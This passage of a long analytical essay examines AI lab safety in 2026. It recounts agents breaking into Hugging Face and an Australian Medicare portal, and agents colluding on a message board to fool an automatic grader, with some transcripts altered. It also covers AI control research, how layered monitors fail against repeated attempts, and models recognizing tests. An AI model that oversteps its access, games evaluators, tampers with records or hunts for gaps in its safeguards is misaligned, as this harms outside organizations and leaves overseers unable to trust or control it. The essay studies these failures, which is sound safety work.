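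He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of the inevitable failures were growing. He called for "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. In Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he traces the company's approach to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. His best-known line, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, was conditional: "If this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over."

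In an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigor and redundancy. In terms of the illustrative sums, he thinks harm per failure has begun to grow faster than the lessons can offset. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

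The failures he cites, including the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during testing and training. So they are better evidence that OpenAI ran dangerous experiments without enough containment than that it learned badly from released products.

Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where a tired mechanic can check the wrong box without causing a disaster. In a passage Zvi reproduces, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience making airplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. OpenAI had said in its 2025 statement that its layered safeguards drew on aerospace and nuclear power. A company that borrows an idea from a field without hiring anyone who has practiced it may not find out which parts are hard.

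OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. OpenAI had paused several times that year, but its main pauses followed failures, so they are examples of the approach Robinson was criticizing.

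Current and former colleagues were divided. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique correct. Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, because if the company has now learned that going much further is too dangerous, it learned this by deploying. Roon's defense works as long as the warning comes before an irreversible failure, which releasing models does not guarantee.

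Brundage then narrowed his objection. He accepted that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but objected to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up sales without speeding up learning. A lab applying this distinction would ask before each release what it expects to learn that it could not learn more safely. OpenAI would have struggled to answer that question for the flattering version of GPT-4o, since some of its testers had already sensed that something was wrong.

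One weakness of the comparison with nuclear plants and airports is that those industries became reliable partly by having accidents, which fits Wildavsky's argument. Tom's Hardware, which is sympathetic to Robinson, says that they learned their lessons "in blood". Airlines got their shared reporting system after the TWA crash, and carrier crews inherited a manual based on past mistakes. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the electrical cables. The fire knocked out many of the plant's safety systems, and regulators then required plants to separate and protect the cables needed for safe shutdown.

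Labs can learn from these accidents without repeating them. Browns Ferry showed that a backup is little use if it runs through the same room as the equipment it backs up. But much of what the nuclear industry learned concerns how reactors behave, which is no help with large models. The industry also survived its accidents, and even after Chernobyl there were people left to study what had happened. If Robinson is right that a loss of control could be irreversible, AI companies cannot become reliable by learning from their own accidents, as his examples did. That makes his remedy harder to carry out and his warning more serious.

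He seems aware of the difficulty. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that he is still working out how to put the change into practice. Zvi thinks that even a lab that succeeded would have the safety culture it needed six months ago, and would need something more within another six. Robinson also wants something beyond safety culture. His essay calls for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before labs build significantly more capable systems. Reactor engineers and airline mechanics cannot supply that science.

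## Operational failure or unsolved science

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further than Robinson. They think a lab could do all its testing, logging and emergency drills perfectly and still build something disastrous, because nobody can yet check what a highly capable AI system will do when it isn't being watched. Other researchers think the labs face ordinary engineering problems that careful staff can manage, mostly with existing methods. The accidents of 2026 offer a way to test both views.

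### The argument that the science is missing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, start from the fact that engineers train a model until its behavior scores well, without writing its goals. Many different sets of internal drives would earn the same score, so the score does not reveal which set the model has, and the difference appears only in circumstances that training did not include. Their example is human evolution, which favored a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners with the taste but almost none of the energy, an outcome nobody could have predicted by watching our ancestors eat fruit. A system able to overpower its developers would also be in circumstances that its training did not include.

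*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares aligning superhuman AI with several difficult kinds of engineering. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, reactors can run out of control faster than their operators can react, and secure computer systems face attackers who look for the one case the designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would combine all these difficulties, and that its builders lack the theory that reactor engineers have. They compare current alignment work with alchemy. They do not think better-run labs would be enough, and want governments to stop the development of such systems.

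If a model behaves well until nobody can stop it, the habits of reliable organizations will help little, because staff will have nothing to report.

Some people inside the labs hold a milder version of this view. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, argued in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. He thought current models were mostly well aligned, but he did not think this was much evidence about later models, which will learn from long periods of acting on their own and produce work that people have to judge without being able to follow it.

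Good experimental support comes from a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and OpenAI. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. In tests, one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and models behaved better when they believed this, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

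The MIRI argument is hard to refute because good behavior in weaker models is consistent with it, while bad behavior counts in its favor. In July 2026 OpenAI described the failures of its long-horizon model as problems it had found and fixed through limited internal use, and Zvi took the same account as a sign that "everything is going as predicted". A defender can reply that finding a way to check a model's goals without relying on its behavior would count against the argument.

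### The argument that labs can manage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a full case for the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that a model might behave well in tests and badly later, but treat this as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. They argue that defenders have advantages because they can examine the model's internals and use other AI systems to help. They also argue that control does not depend on perfect alignment, because a company can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, audit its work and install circuit breakers that cut it off.

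Organizations already rely on people whose intentions they cannot verify. A bank does not know what a clerk will do when unwatched, so it requires two signatures on large payments, limits each clerk's access and has someone else check the books. It still loses some money to fraud but stays in business. Similarly, a lab might not need to prove that a model is safe if it could limit the damage an unsafe one can do. MIRI's researchers would answer that a model, unlike a clerk, might be cleverer than its auditors. If copies of one model both proposed and approved an action, they could also share the same flaw.

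Amodei takes a position between the two. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejected the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but accepted that training is messy enough to go wrong in strange ways. He thought better training, research into models' inner workings, monitoring and public disclosure could handle the danger. His decision in November to delay Anthropic's next model suggests he does not think existing methods are enough.

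After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, along with continued investment in alignment, could overcome this type of risk. Outside security specialists tended to look at management too. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, stressed missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance.

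### Four accidents

To separate the views, it helps to ask whether better operations alone would have prevented the accident, and whether better science alone would have. The table gives the dates of the four cases, all from 2026.

| Accident | When it happened | When the company recognized it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
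| Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | No break-in reported |

### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking skill at OpenAI, but the behavior behind it had started earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a server meant to supply them with software. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent doing this and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

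On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Agents got back on the internet within a day through a different flaw. After Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

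Better operations would very probably have prevented this attack. Staff could have stopped the work in May, in June or after July 5, and each time they had seen agents do something nobody had authorized. An aircraft carrier's crew, by contrast, diverts aircraft over one missing tool. The staff repaired the flaw they found in July, as many competent security teams would have done, but they restarted the work before they understood what the agents had been doing.

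The test was also faulty. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them beforehand would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has published a test of this claim, and an alert helps only if somebody then stops the run. Nobody stopped the run in June.

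Better science would also have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded the wrong behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, OpenAI found that unauthorized probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had increased as training went on. If the company had known how to train a model to give up on an impossible task, the test would have ended with a list of failed tasks, even with the same poor monitoring.

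The outside review came from two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active there before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly took part. They acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so a simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

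OpenAI's report describes the attack as agents trying to find or steal the answers, but the reviewers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing their impossible tasks. Many agents wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's description makes the attack sound like ordinary cheating on a test. An attempt to deceive the evaluator is closer to what worries MIRI, although in the cases the reviewers saw, the evaluator was a program, not a person.

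OpenAI and the reviewers also disagree about the records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reviewers examined roughly 1,300 agent transcripts and found small alterations in about 7 percent of them, where the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. The two accounts may refer to different logs, and it would help to know whether they do, because operations depend on accurate records.

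The review was limited. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. Their scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, and its response. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. In the Hugging Face case, the public has only OpenAI's answers to those questions.

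One of OpenAI's findings makes it harder to classify the failure as either operational or scientific. In preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI therefore already had a partial remedy, but had left it off to measure what the models could do at full strength. Even if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

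### Anthropic's hacking tests

Claude models broke into three real organizations during hacking tests because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied some of the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open and neither company knew. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

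Better operations would have prevented all of these incidents. Anthropic lists checks that it and its partner could have made, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live and reading the logs more thoroughly. None of these checks needed new science. The problem occurred in only about one run in 23,500, so a small sample of logs would probably have missed it.

The case for better science is weaker here because Anthropic had given its models false information. Anthropic calls the accidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the harness being the software that gives a model tools and instructions. That is a fair description of how they started. But in one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that its target was real and continued each time. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real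 attack if the internet were real, then rejected that possibility, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

Better judgment in the models would therefore have cut these attacks short and might have prevented some of them. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but three unplanned incidents cannot establish a trend. This account also comes from Anthropic itself, although the company said in July that it was discussing a review with METR.

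Specialist government testers have made a similar mistake. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside the exercise, including using an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause.

### The Medicare portal

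In June, an OpenAI model got into an Australian government system, though it had not been instructed to attack anything. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble getting the figures and then entered non-public parts of a statistics portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

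OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address (dates from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said they had thought of it as a technical situation and had looked for technical counterparts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

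The delay was entirely an organizational failure. Nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to notice in June, and when staff did find out, they treated a foreign government as they would a software supplier. OpenAI had another disclosure problem that year. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

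Better operations could have prevented the break-in as well as the delay. The model could have searched a stored copy of the web, as OpenAI's agents were supposed to do in the September run, although the task might have been impossible if the copy didn't include the figures. Live monitoring would have protected less reliably, because the model may already be inside the system when somebody reads the alert. Kwon said newer monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which is much faster than in June but still after the hack had happened.

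Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows the need for better science. The models in the hacking tests had been told to break into something, but this model's assignment was harmless, and any adequately aligned model would have reported that it could not find the data. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which is somewhat reassuring about the model's skill but not about its conduct. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving misaligned agents, and its search through past runs costs over $500,000 a day.

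### The September training run

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but when its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question another company's public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were then unsure whether to stop the run, and it continued for about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert.

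Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case (the structured argument that the run was safe enough to carry out) assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model did reach the internet, and the shutdown that was meant to follow an alert failed.

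Better operations would have prevented this one too. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks and says either would have been enough. But OpenAI was already trying to improve its operations, and less than four weeks earlier it had published a plan that promised tighter network limits and faster ways to stop a dangerous run. That work may have been unfinished. Even so, a company that had just had a very public accident, and had good reason to be careful, left a gap and an unreliable off switch.

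The evidence about the science is more troubling. The model did this even though, according to OpenAI, its training signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". At least for the final stage of training, this run therefore can't be explained by OpenAI teaching its agents to cheat. That was a reasonable explanation of the Hugging Face attack, and it implied that OpenAI needed only to stop. One lapse does not prove that the method fails, because a penalty usually makes a behavior rarer without eliminating it at once, and the model was still being trained. Even so, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model, and the wider pause that followed also suggests that it did not trust the penalty to protect it while the network might have gaps.

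### A simple formula for the disagreement

In all four cases, better operations would probably have prevented the harm, which is good evidence that labs should improve them. It is much weaker evidence against MIRI, because every accident involved an operational lapse, and MIRI's claim is about what would happen without one. A simple formula separates the two routes to an accident. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

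risk = u(l + (1 − l)h)

Here *u* is the chance that a model is unsafe, *l* is the chance of an operational lapse that lets an unsafe model do serious harm, and *h* is the chance that an unsafe model defeats sound operations. An unsafe model can cause a disaster either through a lapse, with probability *l*, or by defeating sound operations when there is no lapse, with probability (1 − *l*)*h*.

Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and a lab, through a huge effort, cuts its chance of a lapse from 30 percent to 3 percent.

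| Chance that an unsafe model defeats sound operations (*h*) | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 2.5% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 19.3% | 19.0% | 1% |

The same tenfold improvement removes about two-thirds of the risk if sound defenses nearly always hold, and almost none of it if they nearly always fail. Even a lab that never made a mistake would face a risk of *u* times *h*, which is 2 percent in the first row and 12 percent in the second.

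Most of the dispute is therefore about *h*. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is low and that developers can keep it low. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to 1 for a system much more capable than the people guarding it. They also think *u* is far higher than 20 percent, but *u* affects the size of the risk, not the proportion that better operations can remove. People who agree about everything that happened in 2026 could still disagree about whether a frontier lab should spend its next billion dollars on operations or alignment research.

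Under the formula, halving *u* through better science halves the risk, whatever *h* is. With these numbers, the tenfold cut in lapses reduces the risk by more than half only if *h* is below about 0.19. The cost of either improvement is unknown, so this does not settle how a lab should divide its budget. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment.

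The formula's main weakness is that it treats *u* and *l* as separate, because poor operations can make a model less safe. Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset when it trained early versions of Claude Opus 4. At OpenAI, faulty exercises that agents could not solve honestly helped teach them to probe their surroundings. Good operations can also improve the science. OpenAI learned what its training had rewarded by going back through its logs. If the lab's effort in the second row of the table also cut *u* from 20 to 15 percent, the risk would fall by 36 percent instead of 15. MIRI's researchers could accept this and add that good operations help in this way only with flaws that leave traces in the logs.

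Another difficulty is that *h* changes as models improve. If a lab kept the same defenses, *h* would rise with each generation, and the lab could not tell by how much from a good record with earlier models. Companies that think *h* is manageable need to show that it is still low for each new model.

The 2026 accidents are little help in estimating how well sound defenses would hold against AI agents, because none of them tested such defenses. On September 20 the network blocked the agent's direct attempt to reach the chatbot, and the agent then looked for another way. Agents also got into Hugging Face, a working company with its own security, but they used passwords that some of its users had left exposed on the internet.

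Researchers can try to measure *h* directly. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood, who call their approach AI control, set *u* to 1 by assuming the model was trying to cause harm. They had GPT-4 write programs in which it sometimes hid a flaw. They used a weaker, trusted model to flag suspicious programs and allowed a few human checks. One team designed the defenses and another chose the model's strategy for evading them. This kind of experiment can produce an estimate, which neither side of the wider argument has. But it measures how well the defenses hold against the attacks the second team thought of, and a model more capable than that team might find others.

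## Failures that come from a system searching for gaps

The defenders in Redwood's experiment faced an opponent. The main theories of accidents don't include one, because Perrow and the Berkeley researchers were writing about parts that break, people who make mistakes, and events that coincide. At Three Mile Island, one valve stuck open while two others had been left closed after maintenance. Nothing in the plant was searching for that combination, and a reactor can run for decades without a similar one occurring.

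A burglar who tries each window in turn doesn't need a coincidence to get in, because one unlocked window is enough. An AI system can search for gaps in the same way without being hostile, as the agent in OpenAI's September training run did. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so a model trained on many hard tasks may try one route after another until something works, including routes its developers didn't mean to leave open. These failures concentrate at the weakest point in the defenses, and their number depends on how often the system tries.

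### Four layers and 10,000 attempts

Engineers guard against chance failures by adding independent backups. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, gives the example of a car with several separate brake circuits, each of which fails one time in ten. Two circuits would both fail one time in 100, and three would all fail one time in 1,000.

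A lab can stack its safeguards in the same way. Suppose it has a network filter, limits on what an agent's credentials can access, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer, and each misses one harmful action in ten. If the misses are independent, all four miss the same action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

If each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. That is about 10 percent after 1,000 attempts, 63 percent after 10,000 and 99 percent after 50,000. A company running thousands of agents could quickly reach that many attempts, even if only a small share of the agents looked for a way out.

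Real layers often share a weakness. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami, because mechanics had left the same small seal off each one. Suppose each of the lab's four layers still misses one harmful action in ten, but one in 100 is undetectable to all four, perhaps because they rely on the same log. About 1 percent of harmful actions then get past every layer, so 100 attempts carry about the same risk as 10,000 would if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each would still miss one in ten.

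Attempts that build on earlier ones are even more likely to succeed. A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 settings. Someone who spins the wheels at random has a 63 percent chance of opening it within 10,000 tries, while someone who keeps a list of failed settings is certain to. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are enough. Any safeguard that reveals which layer stopped an attempt gives somewhat similar help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared findings on a message board, so hundreds of agents could use what one had discovered.

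These calculations leave out how staff react. Nearly every attempt in the four-layer example trips at least one safeguard. If staff halt the work at the first alert, the total risk returns to 1 in 10,000. If they halt it for only one in every 100 alerts, the risk rises to about 1 percent, or about 50 percent with the shared blind spot. An aircraft carrier crew's habit of stopping everything over one missing tool seems even more useful against a system that keeps trying than against random faults.

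Stopping for every alert wastes a lot of time when most of them mean nothing. In July 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee. They set off an alarm, but Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms every month, and the guards ignored this one. Guards inside the uranium storage building heard the intruders hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance. A lab that wants its staff to stop at the first alert needs alerts that usually signal a real problem.

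### How extra protection can backfire

Adding more protection against a determined opponent may reduce security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could leave the sites less secure. Perrow had objected to backups because they complicate a machine, and Sagan added reasons related to the people who work alongside the backups.

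An extra part can make the others fail. In an example that Farnam Street quotes, Sagan supposes that 40 percent of an aircraft's engine failures also destroy the remaining engines, for instance by starting a fire. When failures are rare, two engines carry about 0.8 times the risk of one, but three carry about 1.2 times, because any of the three can destroy the others. Boeing did a similar calculation before it gave the 777 two engines. Similarly, each added guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers.

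Adding people may also lead each person to do less. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it still crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects that the large number of reviewers was part of the problem.

Finally, added safety may lead people to take more risk. Sagan explains the Challenger launch this way. All four senior managers at Thiokol dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second O-ring. The cold then stiffened both O-rings. Sagan thought Vaughan's account did not settle why nobody insisted on more time, but his explanation and hers could both be right.

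Norman adds that the most dedicated employees will defeat security measures that get in the way of work, propping locked doors open with wastebaskets because they know the deadline will come but a break-in may not. A researcher at an AI lab might similarly give an agent broad access so it can finish a job overnight.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied that Sagan had shown these effects were possible but not that they were strong. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's individual chance by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn redid the calculation with each additional guard instead lowering that chance by 15 percent, or 5 percent, of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

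| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition cuts 15 percent | Each addition cuts 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the first column implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not think six guards are useless. Guards at some American power plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and he thought a stronger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also keep two people present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe.

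*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could harm the whole system, and shirking also wasted effort and made those failures worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Like Sagan's calculations, the simulation explores what follows from its assumptions and cannot show how often real guard forces behave this way.

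For a lab adding AI monitors, the main worry is that the monitors will fail together. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought an earlier article had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, but he distinguished failures in which one part causes another to fail from those in which something external disables both. Monitors built from copies of the agent's own model may share its blind spots. A monitor must also read what the agent writes, so a misbehaving agent can try to influence it. A fifth monitor of the same kind therefore probably adds little protection, but physically disconnecting the agent from the network adds a lot.

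Even a safeguard that works can help the wrong person. After 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers could not force open. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used one to lock out the captain, then flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

### Parts that all work as specified

The cockpit door worked as its designers intended. Leveson and colleagues think people on both sides of the accident debate have confused this kind of reliability with safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Engineers had calculated that reactors of the Chernobyl design would run for 10,000 years between failures.

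Their clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced a brief, false touchdown signal. Engineers had expected this kind of noise, but the software treated the signal as a real touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander hit the surface even though its legs, software and engines had all met their specifications. A backup computer running the same software would have made the same mistake.

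The OpenAI training exercise that rewarded an agent for copying software was a failure of this kind, because no component broke. A lab that ran such a system very reliably would produce models that cheat more consistently.

This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "reliable." The Berkeley group called an organization reliable if it avoided catastrophes while doing its work, which is closer to what engineers mean by safety. The distinction between reliability and safety still matters to anyone who tries to build a reliable lab by checking its components one at a time.

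Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security, and distinguishes both from reliability. Several years earlier, she and William Young had extended her method of safety analysis to deliberate attacks. They argued that defenders know a lot about a system's design and little about who might attack it, so they should start with the design.

An analyst using this method first lists the few unacceptable losses, then maps who controls what and what information each controller receives. The analyst next asks how each control action could be unsafe: someone might take it when they should not, fail to take it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst looks for causes only after this step, and lists deliberate causes alongside accidental ones. For example, operators can act on false information about their equipment because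 of poor design, as with the misleading light at Three Mile Island, or because of sabotage, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and fed the operators normal-looking readings.

At a lab, the loss might be an agent altering someone else's computer, and the control action might be halting the agent's run. In 2026, OpenAI's staff failed to halt a run in June, restarted work too soon in July and were slow to halt a run in September. Applying the method would have identified all three possibilities in advance, without requiring anyone to guess what the agents would try.

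Young and Leveson admit that nobody can prove such an analysis complete, and an agent that tries many routes may well find one the analysts missed. When Young and Leveson described the extension in 2014, they had some promising case studies but had not finished comparing it with conventional attack exercises. The method seems strongest where it leads to a design that rules out a whole class of losses, as an isolated network does.

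### Organizations that face opponents

Researchers in the Berkeley tradition did consider adversaries. La Porte's *Challenges of Assuring High Reliability When Facing Suicidal Terrorism* (2009) addresses the subject, and Schulman and Roe's *Managing for Reliability in an Age of Terrorism* (2009) opens with an imagined coordinated attack on the electricity supply. But the tradition's original evidence came from sites with good records against hazards that were not trying to defeat them.

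High-reliability researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, but in war speed may matter more than safety. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing accident rates in peace and in combat and found none. They pointed instead to the cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner as a sign of what combat stress can do.

A more recent case fits their worry. Between December 2024 and May 2025, while fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea, the carrier Harry S. Truman lost three fighter jets. A cruiser escorting it shot one down, another went overboard, reportedly as the ship turned hard to avoid Houthi fire, and a third fell into the sea when the system meant to stop it on landing failed. The aircrews survived. No enemy weapon hit the ship, but the fighting evidently still worsened its accident record.

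The people who guard nuclear weapons have thought harder about opponents, including their own employees. American rules require at least two people to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, and Russian guard forces use three. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. An AI agent at a lab is in much the same position, since it already has passwords and a legitimate reason to be on the network.

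The American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide warns that organizations proud of their carefully chosen staff tend to assume that disloyalty happens only in other organizations. After Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sent the army against Sikh separatists in June 1984, Sikh bodyguards remained in her personal security unit, and two of them killed her that October. A lab that believes its models are better aligned than its competitors' could make a similar mistake.

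Nuclear regulators also define the attack a site must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers and their capabilities. They call this the design basis threat. Bunn notes that American weapons facilities must be able to defeat a larger threat than commercial power plants. The level is partly political, because it determines how much the owner pays and how much danger the public accepts. A lab could publish an equivalent, stating how capable a model its containment must hold, with which tools and for how long. The lab would have to revise this standard with each new generation of models, whereas the abilities of armed attackers change slowly.

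A reliable organization loses some of its usual strengths when it has to defend against attackers. It can't rule out a successful attack the way a reactor operator rules out a precluded event, because attackers adapt to its precautions. Secrecy also conflicts with the constant talk among departments that the Berkeley researchers admired. If a lab circulates the details of its safety tests widely, they may end up in its next model's training data, but restricting them leaves fewer staff able to notice flaws in the tests.

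### Tests that a model can recognize

A long record without incidents reassures people because they assume a dangerous fault would have shown up. Suppose a model would do something harmful in one of every 100 real tasks, and a lab gives it 500 test tasks. If the model behaves in tests as it does in use, it has only a 0.7 percent chance of passing them all, so a clean result is strong evidence that the model is not that harmful. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, that chance rises to 61 percent, and a clean result is only weak evidence.

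Models can often tell tests from real use. In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

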